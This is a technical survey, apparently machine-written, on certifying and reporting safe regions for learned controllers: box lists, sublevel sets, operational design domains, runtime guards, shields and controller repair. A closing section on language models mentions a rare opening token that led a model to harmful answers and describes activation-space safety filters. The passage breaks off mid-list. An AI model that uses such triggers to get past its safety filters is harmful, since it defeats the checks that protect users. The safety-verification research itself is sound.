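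## Reporting a certified region to the people who rely on it

Pilots, plant operators and certification assessors have to decide whether a situation lies inside a certified region. They receive the region as a list of boxes, a union of polytopes, a function with a level, or a single box, depending on the method that computed it.

### Four ways to write down a region

Marzari and colleagues illustrate the list form with a network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from 0 to 1. Its safe set consists of two boxes:

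- x₁ from 0.5 to 1, with x₂ from 0 to 1
- x₁ from 0 to 0.24, with x₂ from 0 to 0.49

A reader can see that the point (0.6, 0.3) is in the first box. Thousands of boxes are too many to check by eye, but a computer can find the right one if it stores the cuts that produced them. With 16,384 cells of equal size, it needs 14 comparisons. Marzari and colleagues keep their lists short by setting a minimum side length for boxes, which leaves out safe areas narrower than that.

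A summary of the list has to lie inside the safe region. Giving only the overall range of each variable can include unsafe states. In the example, both ranges run from 0 to 1, and 38% of the resulting square is not safe. The largest single box inside the region is the first on the list, which covers 81% of the safe area. A single box usually leaves out more of the region in higher dimensions. The largest box inside a disc covers 64% of its area, while the largest inside a ball covers 20% of the volume in four dimensions and 6% in six.

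| Form | Exactness | Size in d dimensions | Membership test | Readable by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of boxes | follows slanted borders in steps | 2d numbers per box, often thousands of boxes | a few comparisons, if the computer stores the cuts | one box at a time |
| Union of polytopes | can match the straight borders of a ReLU network exactly | d + 1 numbers per side | one weighted sum per side | only as a plot |
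| Sublevel set | allows curved borders, but only in shapes that V can take | the parameters of V, plus the level ρ | one evaluation of V | only as a plot |
| Single inner box | leaves out everything that does not fit in the box | 2d numbers | d range checks | yes |

The number of parameters needed to describe a sublevel set depends on V. For the four-variable pendulum of Junnarkar and colleagues, a quadratic V has 10 coefficients. The V they trained for the experiment with a disturbance includes a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, which has about 17,000 parameters. A computer can evaluate either V almost instantly, but a person cannot tell from the parameters whether a given angle is safe.

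Developers can give the detailed region to the software and a single inner box to the operator. Every starting state in the box is certified, but the box leaves out some certified starting states.

### What to state along with the region

The same set of starting states can be safe for a pendulum with one rod and unsafe for a pendulum with a heavier one, so people can't rely on a certified region without knowing its assumptions. The table shows an example of a complete entry for the pendulum with a disturbance and a trained controller.

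| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | the state stays in the region, and the output meets a performance bound |
| Horizon | unlimited |
| Model | rod of 0.5 m and 0.15 kg, damping of 0.1 N·m·s/rad, torque limit of 0.75 N·m, time steps of 0.01 s |
| Disturbance | at most 0.075 N·m on the motor |
| Strength of guarantee | proof by α,β-CROWN, within a box that Junnarkar and colleagues estimated from samples |
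| Proved safe | 12.5 rad²/s, projected onto angle and velocity |
| Proved unsafe | nothing |
| Unknown | all other states |

Some of these entries limit the result more than a plot would suggest. The mass is fixed in the model, so the certificate does not cover a rod of 0.16 kg. The model also uses Euler's method, which treats the rates of change as constant during each time step, so the proof applies to this discrete-time approximation and not to the continuous pendulum. The verifier skips a small neighbourhood of the point where the state and the disturbance are both zero.

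The strength of the guarantee needs its own line because "certified" and "verified" can mean a proof that covers every starting state in the region, a statistical bound on the fraction of the region that is unsafe, or a bound on the probability that the next run fails.

The safe, unsafe and unknown shares need different responses. More computing may turn an unknown cell into a safe one, but only a change to the controller or the system can fix an unsafe one. Combining the shares into one figure hides this difference. In the braking task of Geng and colleagues, for example, a reader could take "44% certified" to mean "44% safe", although the figure includes proofs of violation. A reader could also make the opposite mistake and treat every cell outside the safe share as dangerous, including those that are only undecided.

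In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests questions that regulators can ask applicants, including where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie and what the system should not be used for. The safe share helps to answer the first question, but answering the second also requires the unsafe and unknown shares.

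### Volume, axes and projections

Even a correct region can mislead people when it is reduced to a number or a picture. Like a violation rate, the volume of a region gives every state equal weight, however rarely the system visits it. Suppose one controller has a proof for 95% of the starting states, but 40% of actual runs begin in the remaining 5%. Another has a proof for only 70% of the starting states, but 99% of its runs begin in those states. The second controller has the smaller region, but its proof covers a much larger share of actual runs.

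To compare certified regions properly, an assessor needs the operational profile, which gives the probability of each condition in practice. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) calls for the description of a learned component's domain to include the distributions of its parameters as well as their ranges. The share of conditions a region covers, when weighted by probability, is only as reliable as the profile, and a new route or operator can change the profile without changing the region. It is therefore safer to report both the weighted and unweighted shares.

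Percentages for single variables also mislead. A box that covers 90% of each of ten axes contains only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the volume. Nearly two thirds of the combinations of values lie outside it, although a chart with ten bars at 90% makes the result look almost complete. To contain 90% of the volume, the box would have to cover about 99% of every axis.

Testing has the same problem. If two parameters have ten intervals each, ten tests along the diagonal reach every interval of both parameters but only 10 of the 100 combinations. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) therefore count combinations. Their example is VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They divide the altitude difference into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical speed into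 32, and the time to closest approach into 60. This gives more than 6 million combinations, so their 1.97 million recorded states could reach at most a third of them. They then remove combinations that cannot lead to a conflict, such as a large altitude difference just before the aircraft pass each other, which reduces the number to cover by about 60%. The method lists every remaining combination that no recorded state has reached. This list is more useful to an assessor than a percentage because it shows what to test next.

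A projection can hide a condition altogether. Junnarkar and colleagues plot only the pendulum's angle and velocity, although their region also depends on the two numbers in the controller's memory. Their plots include a pendulum state x_P if

min V(x_P, x_K) ≤ ρ, taken over all controller states x_K

A plotted point is therefore certified for at least one state of the controller's memory, but not necessarily for every one. A smaller example shows how much this can matter. Let p be the plant's state, k the controller's memory, V = (p − k)² + k² and ρ = 1.

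| What the plot assumes about k | Certified values of p |
|---|---|
| the most favourable value for each p (a projection) | −1.41 to 1.41 |
| always 0 at the start | −1 to 1 |
| anything from −0.5 to 0.5 | about −0.37 to 0.37 |

At p = 1.2, the projection is right if k = 0.6, where V is 0.72, but wrong if k = 0, where V is 1.44. The projection is still useful to an operator who can set the memory before each run, because they can choose the most favourable value. If the controller always starts with its memory at zero, the second row is the right one to report. For a hidden quantity that nobody can set or measure, such as friction, only the last kind of plot is safe, and its range must include every value the quantity can take.

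### Declaring where the system may operate

A developer who wants to sell a system has to turn the region into a declared set of operating conditions, which the car industry calls the operational design domain. SAE J3016 (2021) defines the terminology of automated driving, and ISO 34503 (2023) specifies how to describe such a domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the shared idea as the conditions under which an automated driving system is expected to function, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. A full description lists the range of each parameter and how the parameters depend on one another. Separate ranges cannot express, for example, that an aircraft's permitted landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

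Aviation uses the term "operational design domain" differently from carmakers. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA calls the operating conditions of the whole system the operational domain. It uses "operational design domain" for the more detailed conditions of the machine-learning component, which can include the brightness or blur of a camera image. As Werner and colleagues point out, the carmakers' operational design domain is therefore closer to EASA's operational domain. An assessor who reads documents from both industries has to check whether a stated domain belongs to the vehicle or to the network inside it.

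Under either name, a declared domain inherits the proof only if

declared domain ⊆ certified region

In the one-variable example with the clipped controller, the partition algorithm proved the starts from 0 to 2.0625 safe for five steps. A developer may declare the range from 0 to 2 but not from 0 to 2.1, even though every start up to about 2.13 is safe. The developer can accept the smaller domain or run more verification. If the certified region is a list of cells, the developer can check that the declared domain lies inside it by confirming that no unsafe or unknown cell overlaps the domain. If the region is a sublevel set, the developer must also prove that V(x) ≤ ρ for every x in the domain.

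The operational design domain and the certified region also have to apply to the same part of a run. An operational design domain usually limits conditions throughout operation, whereas many certified regions contain only starting states. The system may leave those states during a run, and the certificate does not justify treating a state outside the region as a new starting state. An invariant set avoids this problem because a system that starts inside it stays inside.

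Under EASA's guidance, the component's domain may be narrower than the system's, so that the component works only where it performs well enough. In exceptional cases, a parameter's range may also be wider than the system's, to improve the model's performance. Extra training data from outside the certified region do not weaken the proof, but the region must include every condition in which the controller is controlling the system.

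The guidance also requires test data that cover the whole domain, which is much weaker than requiring a proof. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once a single recorded state falls inside it, even if the network would fail at every other point there. They describe coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

The 2024 guidance does not cover reinforcement learning, the usual way of training the controllers discussed here. EASA (2026) proposed a new issue that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present, and opened it for comment until 12 August. Separately, in response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

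### Deriving a domain from recorded data

For a complicated system, experts may be unable to write down the domain in advance. Christensen and colleagues derive it from records of past operation:

1. Sort the recorded conditions into those that belong to the domain and those that do not, and set some of the first group aside for calibration.
2. Merge records that are closer together than the sensors can distinguish.
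3. Place a bell-shaped function αᵢ on each remaining record xᵢ in the domain. It equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance, more steeply if the record is isolated.
4. Combine these functions into one score, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − α_N(x)).
5. Narrow the functions until every record known to lie outside the domain has a score below a chosen limit.
6. Use the calibration records to choose a threshold ζ, and accept a condition x if α(x) ≥ ζ.

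If two records give a point the values 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give it almost 0, its score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The threshold ζ comes from conformal prediction. With 999 calibration records and a permitted exclusion rate of 10%, it is the 100th lowest score. A new record from the domain, drawn the same way as the calibration records, has a probability of at most 100/1,000 of scoring below ζ.

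This guarantee makes it unlikely that the domain leaves out a condition that belongs to it. A certified region must instead exclude every unsafe condition, which is what a safety proof ensures. The whole space would meet this guarantee perfectly, even with unsafe conditions in it, and an empty certified region would be sound because it contains none. The method also never runs the controller or checks a safety property. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions recorded as part of the domain stay inside it, and that valid conditions nobody recorded stay out.

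In an experiment with 622,110 recorded states of a vertical collision-avoidance system, the derived domain contained only 59% of the test points that lay in the known domain when the threshold was set for a 10% exclusion rate. This is consistent with the guarantee because the 10% applies to new records that resemble the old ones, and many of the test points came from parts of the domain that the records never reached. The 59% therefore reflects coverage of the domain's volume rather than of the states encountered in use.

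The method is good at leaving out gaps in the data. In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues marked as forbidden the dangerous states in which the aircraft are within 300 feet vertically and 8 seconds of their closest approach. The convex hull of the permitted records wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from this forbidden region. The new method included 4.2%, and 0.55% once it also used recorded states from the forbidden region. Even 0.55% would be unacceptable for a region presented as containing no unsafe states.

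A data-derived domain and a certified region work well together because the first describes the conditions that occur in practice and the second describes the conditions that have a safety proof. The system is likely to meet conditions that are in the data-derived domain but outside the certified region, so these are good targets for further verification or for retraining the controller.

### Whether readers draw the right conclusion

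A proof cannot show whether an operator will read the region correctly. Junnarkar and colleagues measure certified area and computing time, and Christensen and colleagues measure how well a derived domain matches a known one. Neither experiment involves an operator or an assessor. EASA's guidance calls for experts to review the parameters of a component's domain, their ranges and their dependencies. This review checks whether the description is right, but it doesn't test whether users understand it. In the conference paper, EASA warns that operators may trust the outputs of an AI system too much or too little, and they could do the same with a map of safe conditions.

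Researchers could run a simple, direct test of whether operators read a certified region correctly by showing them one and asking which of several starting states it certifies. Some of these states should lie inside the projection but lack a proof for the controller's actual memory. Researchers should count the two kinds of wrong answer separately, because accepting an uncertified start is far more dangerous than rejecting a certified one.

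## Using the region as a guard at run time

A controller may act fifty times a second, which is too fast for an operator to compare each state with a map. A guard is a program that makes this comparison automatically. At every control step, it does the following:

1. Estimate the current state from the sensors.
2. Test whether the state lies in the certified region.
3. If it does, let the learned controller act.
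4. If it does not, hand control to a fallback controller that has its own safety proof.

Engineers call this a Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems while a simple, trusted controller could take over if needed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback controller only has to maintain or restore safety, so a delivery robot's fallback might simply stop the robot.

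### Testing the next state as well as the current one

If a learned controller has a certified invariant set, the state stays inside it as long as the model is right, and the guard intervenes only when something happens that the model left out. For the many learned controllers without a certified set, the guard can use an invariant set of the fallback controller instead, but it must check more than the current state.

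In the one-variable example, the next state is 1.5x + u, with u between −1 and 1. Suppose an unverified controller chooses u, and the fallback is the clipped controller, which bisection certified on the interval from −1.9375 to 1.9375. A state of 1.5 is inside the interval. If the unverified controller picks u = 0 there, the state moves to 2.25, and switching to the fallback is then too late because even u = −1 leads to 2.375.

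The guard therefore computes the next state before it lets the action through, and accepts the action only if

|1.5x + u| ≤ 1.9375

At x = 1.5, this allows u up to −0.3125. For |x| up to 0.625, it allows every action. The safety argument does not depend on how the unverified controller works, because either the guard has confirmed that the next state is inside the interval, or the fallback acts and invariance keeps the state inside.

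If the verifier certifies a smaller region than the fallback can actually keep safe, the guard restricts the unverified controller more than necessary. Had it certified only the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, the unverified controller would have full freedom only for |x| up to 0.33. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for path-following mobile robots. Its guard has several certified fallbacks, constructs a safe region for the current context at run time, and switches between fallbacks to give the unverified controller as much freedom as possible. The system stayed safe under injected faults and when the main controller was a network trained by imitation.

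### Why a finite horizon is not enough

Suppose the guard used the set of starts that are safe for five steps instead of an invariant set. The border of this set is at about 2.13, so a start at 2.1 passes the test. The clipped controller applies its strongest correction, u = −1, but the state still moves to 2.15, 2.23, 2.34, 2.51 and 2.76. These five steps are safe, as certified, but the sixth takes the state to 3.14, over the limit of 3.

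Repeating the test at every step does not help. A state that starts at 2.1 passes the test, then moves to 2.15 and fails it. No fallback with the same limits on u can bring it back from either point, because above 2 even the strongest correction gives a next state of 1.5x − 1, which is larger than x. For indefinite operation, the guard needs an invariant set, which cannot extend beyond 2 in this system.

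A finite-horizon certificate can cover a run that ends before the horizon, such as a landing. It can also cover indefinite operation if the verifier shows that every run is in an invariant set at the horizon. For example, a run that starts at 1.95, just outside the certified interval, enters it at 1.925 after one step and stays inside.

### Shrinking the region for sensor error

The guard tests an estimate x̂ rather than the true state x. If the error is at most ε, the true state can be anywhere from x̂ − ε to x̂ + ε, so the guard may accept x̂ only if this whole range is certified. In the example, this lowers the limit for the estimate by ε, from 1.9375 to 1.8375 when ε = 0.1. A true state of 1.8 can then produce an estimate of 1.9, which fails the test. Only true states up to 1.7375, which is 2ε below the original limit, are sure to pass.

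The test of the next state needs a larger correction because the plant multiplies the error by 1.5. The next state could be as high as 1.5(x̂ + ε) + u, so the largest acceptable u is lower by 0.15.

The same reasoning applies to other forms of region. For a list of cells, the guard accepts an estimate if the box of possible true states overlaps only safe cells. For a sublevel set V(x) ≤ ρ, it can require

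V(x̂) ≤ ρ − Lε

where L is the most that V can change per unit of distance. The loss grows with the number of state variables. If sensor error takes 5% off the half-width of a box in each of six dimensions, about 74% of the volume is left.

Using a smaller region makes the membership test safe despite sensor error, but the fallback controller also acts on the inaccurate state estimate. The clipped controller tolerates this because, near the edge of its interval, an estimate that is off by 0.1 is still above 1. The command is therefore still −1, and the interval remains invariant. A controller whose command changes steeply near the border could lose its invariant set, so the proof should include the sensor error from the start.

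In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) treat the error e in the state estimate x̂ = x + e as a disturbance. They work backward from the horizon on a grid of states to compute how close each run comes to failure if the errors are always as harmful as possible. The result is approximate between grid points, so a strict proof would also need a margin for that approximation.

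They applied the method to a taxiing aircraft, as Katz and colleagues had done with a cell-to-cell graph. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. With error bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the errors on simulated test images, the aircraft is safe for 20 seconds from its starting state on the centreline. At 99.7%, the same formula fails, while others with different gains remain safe. The aircraft can overcorrect and leave the runway if the formula reacts too strongly to the position estimate, or drift sideways while appearing aligned if it reacts too strongly to the heading estimate. The guarantee does not cover errors outside the bounds, and a real camera may produce more of them than the simulator did.

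In a second study, Lin and colleagues used the computation to build a guard for a rover that drives among obstacles on the Moon at night. While the rover's headlights are off, its position error grows by up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis. Turning the lights on removes the error but uses a lot of energy. The team computed, for each state, how long the rover can drive in the dark before it might enter a state from which it would crash even with perfect sensing. The guard turns the lights on before that time runs out. It turns them on slightly earlier for a neural controller than for the conventional controller that the network imitates, partly because α,β-CROWN's bounds on the network are loose.

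Random testing of the conventional controller missed many unsafe states, even with 10,000 simulations from each grid state, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

### The gap between the model and the world

Reality can differ from the model because of sensor error or because a learned camera model is inaccurate. Geng and colleagues, whose certificates hold only for the closed loop with a learned camera model, compared that loop with the real one from 20 starts per task. The average difference in state was between 0.07% and 0.8% of each variable's range on three tasks, and 4.45% on the braking task. The "real" images came from simulators.

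A guard can allow for such differences if it has a bound on them. If the safety margin is a distance and the real run is never more than δ from the modelled one, a cell whose margin is at least δ in the model is also safe in reality. A cell with a lower bound of 0.08 on its margin therefore keeps its certificate when δ = 0.05 but loses it when δ = 0.10. The averages from 20 starts are not such a bound, and Geng and colleagues leave finding one to future work. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) has the same limitation. Its method settles more than 80% of the state space on a colour-image problem that earlier methods had not solved, but no formal guarantee connects the learned camera to the one it replaces.

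Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. The bound varies with the state, and they prove that it holds over the whole state space, including states without data. Engineers can then design a controller for the simple model that tolerates this difference. The bound does not cover the difference between the simulator and the physical machine.

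#### Learning the margin during operation

Another approach is to start with a large safety margin and reduce it as the running system provides evidence. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use a barrier function h that is zero or more in safe states. A filter changes the controller's action as little as possible so that

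predicted h(x′) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

where x′ is the next state, γ is a number above 0 and at most 1, and c is the margin for model error. If the true h(x′) falls short of the prediction by at most c, the next state is safe. The filter begins with a margin that is known to be large enough and tests smaller ones on the data that arrive.

Suppose a candidate margin may be too small in at most 10% of steps. Its evidence score starts at 1. After each step, the method multiplies the score by 1.05 if the shortfall was within the margin and by 0.55 if it was not. If the true risk were exactly 10%, the average factor would be 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the score would not tend to grow. If the true risk is 10% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The method can therefore check the score after every step and accept the margin as soon as the score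 reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. Unlike conformal prediction, the method needs no calibration data from before the run.

The score shows only that the risk was low at some time in the past. To use the margin now, Trakas and colleagues need a known limit on how much the risk could have risen since. They also need to know the large starting margin in advance, which is hard if nobody knows the model error.

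In 200 simulated runs through a maze, the best variant cut the average margin by 48% and the mission time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The risk stayed below its limit of 30% per step in every run, but that limit is high for a safety-critical system. The paper's bound on the chance of leaving the safe set reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible certificate.

#### A quadcopter outside its assumptions

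*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no guard under its nominal model. It uses 81 simple quadcopter controllers that share one Lyapunov function. Each controller keeps the state inside the same sublevel set, so the state also stays there when the system switches between them in any order. A network trained by reinforcement learning selects one of the 81 every 0.1 seconds. A bad selection can reduce performance but cannot move the state outside the certified set.

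They then used a physics simulator to test conditions that broke the assumptions. For comparison, they trained a second network to choose from 81 controllers that are each stable but for which they found no shared Lyapunov function. Each figure below comes from 200 runs. "Safe" means the quadcopter stayed above a minimum height and did not drift or tilt too far. "On time" means it reached its target by a deadline.

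| Condition | Certified set: safe | Certified set: on time | Uncertified set: safe | Uncertified set: on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong mass, inertia and motor strength | 100% | 22.5% | 100% | 6.5% |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensor delay of 60 ms | 100% | 100% | 2% | 81.5% |
| Model errors, 1.5 m/s wind, noise and 60 ms delay | 100% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

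With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no method was safe. Tsai and colleagues say their certificate does not cover delay or model errors, so the 100% figures are test results. The table also does not show that the certificate caused the difference, because the uncertified controllers span a wider range of gains, and high gains often make a system more sensitive to delay.

### A verified controller that follows an unverified planner

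Some robots get their plans from generative models, such as diffusion models or models that read images and text. With millions of parameters, these are far too large for closed-loop verification. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, therefore verify a small network that follows the plans:

1. The planner generates a plan, which is a list of positions and other states to pass through.
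2. A tracking network with two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units reads the distance to the next few points on the plan and steers towards them.
3. A verifier computes a reachable tube for a small box of starting states and all disturbances up to a known size.
4. If the tube avoids the obstacles and ends in the goal, the plan goes into a library. Otherwise, the method discards it.
5. At run time, the planner proposes a new plan, and the robot follows the most similar plan in the library.

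The planner's size does not affect verification because a finished plan is a list of fixed numbers. For a quadcopter in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion model were safe when the quadcopter executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe with the tracking network. Tracking helped more for a model that plans from images and text, but only 16% of that model's 50 plans were safe even with tracking. With a plan from the library, the system is proved safe from every start in the box.

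The library reaches 100% because it contains only plans that passed, so these percentages do not show that the planner has improved. No proof shows that the planner will produce a certifiable plan for a new task, or that the chosen plan does what the user asked. If someone tells a robot to drive over one object and avoid the others, the verifier can check whether the tube avoids the marked obstacles, but not whether the marks match the instruction. The nearest plan in the library may also take a different route from the one the planner proposed.

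The proof also depends on the map and the model of the robot. If an obstacle moves, the stored tubes remain valid, and Nath and colleagues could check a whole set of them against new obstacles in about 0.12 seconds. Computing a tube for a quadcopter with 12 state variables took 36 minutes, so the quadcopter cannot verify a completely new plan while it flies. In tests, a physical wheeled robot stayed inside the computed tube, which supports the model but does not prove it correct.

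### Exclusion and shielding

The simplest way to handle conditions outside the region is not to operate in them. This requires no further proof about the learned controller, but if conditions change during a run, the system must be able to stop safely in time.

A shield uses the learned controller's actions and changes only those that would take the state out of the safe set. In the one-variable example at x = 1.5, the clipped fallback would replace an unsafe u = 0 with −1, while a shield could replace it with −0.3125, the closest acceptable value. The shield changes the action less, but it lets the state reach the border of the safe set, where the next u has to be −0.96875 or lower. Jäger and colleagues warn that such filters can chatter, switching their commands rapidly back and forth.

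In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use data to estimate which actions are safe for a shield to allow. From every state in the set they construct, some sequence of actions keeps the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The system usually ends those N steps inside the set, so the shield can start another N-step period, but the guaranteed probability of staying inside throughout falls with each period. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 periods.

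Hashimoto and colleagues' theory covers a set fixed in advance and tested on independent data. A shield that learns during operation chooses and tests the set on the same data, so they describe the online version as a practical template that needs a separate certification step before the guarantee applies.

### Repairing the controller

If a guard keeps overriding the same action, that is evidence of a fault that engineers could remove. Suppose a controller in the one-variable example wrongly outputs u = 0.5 at x = 1.5. The state moves to 2.75, which is still below the limit of 3, but from there even u = −1 leads to 3.125. Blocking the action at 2.75 would not prevent the failure, because the earlier output at 1.5 had already made it unavoidable. Retraining can correct that output, but it changes the controller everywhere and may cause new failures.

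ReachECO, which Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, uses the failed proof to find the choice that needs to change. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each. The steps are as follows:

1. Compute the reachable boxes forward until one of them leads to an unsafe state.
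2. Search for other actions from that box that keep every possible next state safe.
3. If there are none, go back one step and search for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
4. Combine the requirements from all failures, and choose one action per cell that satisfies them while staying close to the original controller.
5. Verify again from the earliest step that the changes affect.

In the example, step 2 finds no safe action at 2.75. Step 3 returns to 1.5, where u = −1 leads to 1.25, and the system stays safe from there. If the reachable set stops growing before any failure occurs, the repaired controller stays safe indefinitely.

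Requirements must be combined because fixing two failures may require different actions in the same cell. When they do, ReachECO searches for earlier changes that avoid the conflict. It always terminates, and any controller it returns as safe has a proof. It can also return "unknown" because no repair exists, its bounds are too loose, or its list of alternative actions is too short.

The main test was adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not hit a slower car ahead. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time when started from about 96% of the states from which braking can still prevent a crash. When Kresse and colleagues gave it only the definition of a collision and limited its repairs to full braking, this took 19 seconds on average. When they also gave it the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and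 changed the action in about 8% of the cells. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller on its failures also led to a proof, but took 25 seconds and changed the action in about 97% of the cells. ReachECO's repairs raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

ReachECO also certified three spacecraft docking controllers up to the moment of docking. In the controller with the most observed failures, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. No tool in the 2026 closed-loop competition proved the competition's docking problem, but the controllers differ, so this does not show that ReachECO's verifier is stronger.

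A third test, with a simulated car, shows why a repair may change actions that were never dangerous. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not rule out a failure after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. Simulated runs almost never visited several of the changed areas, so either the simulations had missed rare failures or the bounds were too loose. Which explanation is right doesn't matter for certification, as long as the new actions still accomplish the task.

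The search becomes slow when the choice that makes failure unavoidable comes many steps before the failure. On a smaller version of the cruise-control problem, recording the states from which ReachECO had found no escape cut the repair time from 163 seconds to 29. All three test systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to systems with more the most important open problem.

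## Whether a safe region can be certified for a language model

ReachECO and the other methods for controllers work on systems with few state variables. A language model is a network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. To certify a region of prompts the way verifiers certify starting states of a pendulum, four conditions would have to hold:

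- The inputs have few dimensions, and nearby inputs lead to similar behaviour.
- A model of the environment gives every input that can follow each output.
- A mathematical rule defines harm.
- The network is small enough to bound over a whole set of inputs.

### Testing the conditions

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Halving the range of every token once would produce about a million cells, each with 50,000²⁰ prompts. The number of prompts alone would not rule out a proof, because tight bounds can certify a large cell in one call. But splitting helps only if the bounds tighten as the cells shrink. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so even a narrow range of them contains unrelated words, and a cell may have to shrink to a single prompt before the model behaves the same way throughout it.

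A language model turns each token into a vector, and words with similar meanings often have similar vectors. A verifier could bound the model's outputs over a small box of vectors, but most points in the box would not correspond to any text, and one word can reverse the meaning of a request. A single token can also change the rest of an answer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) found an unlikely opening token, "IAA", after which a model gave answers that their test flagged as harmful.

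A chatbot's environment is its user, and no equation predicts the user's next message. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) states that extending its estimates of rare harmful answers from single questions to conversations requires a model of how users respond. A verifier could instead allow for every possible message, as it does for every disturbance up to a given size when verifying a controller. Restricting the first prompt would then achieve little, because the user could send the excluded text in the second message.

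Small risks also accumulate over long conversations, as *TRACE* (2026) shows. If every answer has a probability of at least p of being unsafe when all earlier ones were safe, the chance of T safe answers in a row is at most (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 0.1%, this upper limit is about 90% for 100 answers and 37% for 1,000. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a bound that falls more slowly. It groups the turns of a conversation into modes and looks for the worst path through a graph that links modes much as a cell-to-cell graph links cells.

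For a pendulum, a limit on the angle defines failure. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness, by contrast, has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to choose an oracle, a program that labels each answer acceptable or not. Their privacy oracle rejects any answer that contains one of 3,294 listed email addresses. It is exact for those addresses but ignores all others. Their toxicity oracle uses another neural network and can repeat that network's mistakes. A proof that uses an oracle is therefore limited by how accurately the oracle identifies harm.

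Language models are far too large to meet the size condition. The controllers in the 2026 closed-loop competition had at most a thousand neurons, while the language models that Wadhwa and colleagues tested have 4 to 70 billion parameters. A 500-token answer also takes 500 passes through the network, each dependent on the randomly sampled tokens before it, so overestimates could compound as they do for controllers over a long horizon.

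### Learned safe sets in a model's activations

Since text is discrete, some researchers define the region over the model's hidden states instead. Each layer computes a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, at every token. These lists lie in a continuous space, where a region can have a shape and a border.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn a polytope in this space. They run the model on texts labelled safe or unsafe, record the hidden states, and pass them through a small network that helps to separate different kinds of harm. Training then places flat borders so that safe examples satisfy all of the conditions

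φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ, for k = 1, …, K

and unsafe examples violate at least one. Here f is the processed hidden state, φₖ is the direction of a border and ξₖ its threshold. If a hidden state falls outside the polytope while the model is writing, the method searches for a nearby one inside and continues from there.

Zhang and colleagues derive their preimage polytopes from sound bounds. Chen and colleagues instead fit their polytope to examples, and it classified 84% to 91% of test examples correctly, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks a rigorous theory and that existing results on learning polytopes rely on assumptions that are hard to verify.

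In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) needed only two boundaries to separate safe from unsafe examples in most categories of harm. On a model with 9 billion parameters, accuracy was between 95% and 99% in the 13 categories with results. This suggests that the boundary between safe and unsafe can be simple even in a space with many dimensions. But they took the test and training examples from the same dataset and did not include adversarial prompts.

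#### How BarrierSteer works

BarrierSteer, which Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, introduce, is the closest analogue to a barrier certificate. It replaces the flat borders with neural networks:

1. Run the language model on labelled answers and record the hidden state at every token. Each token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, because the labels do not show where the harm begins.
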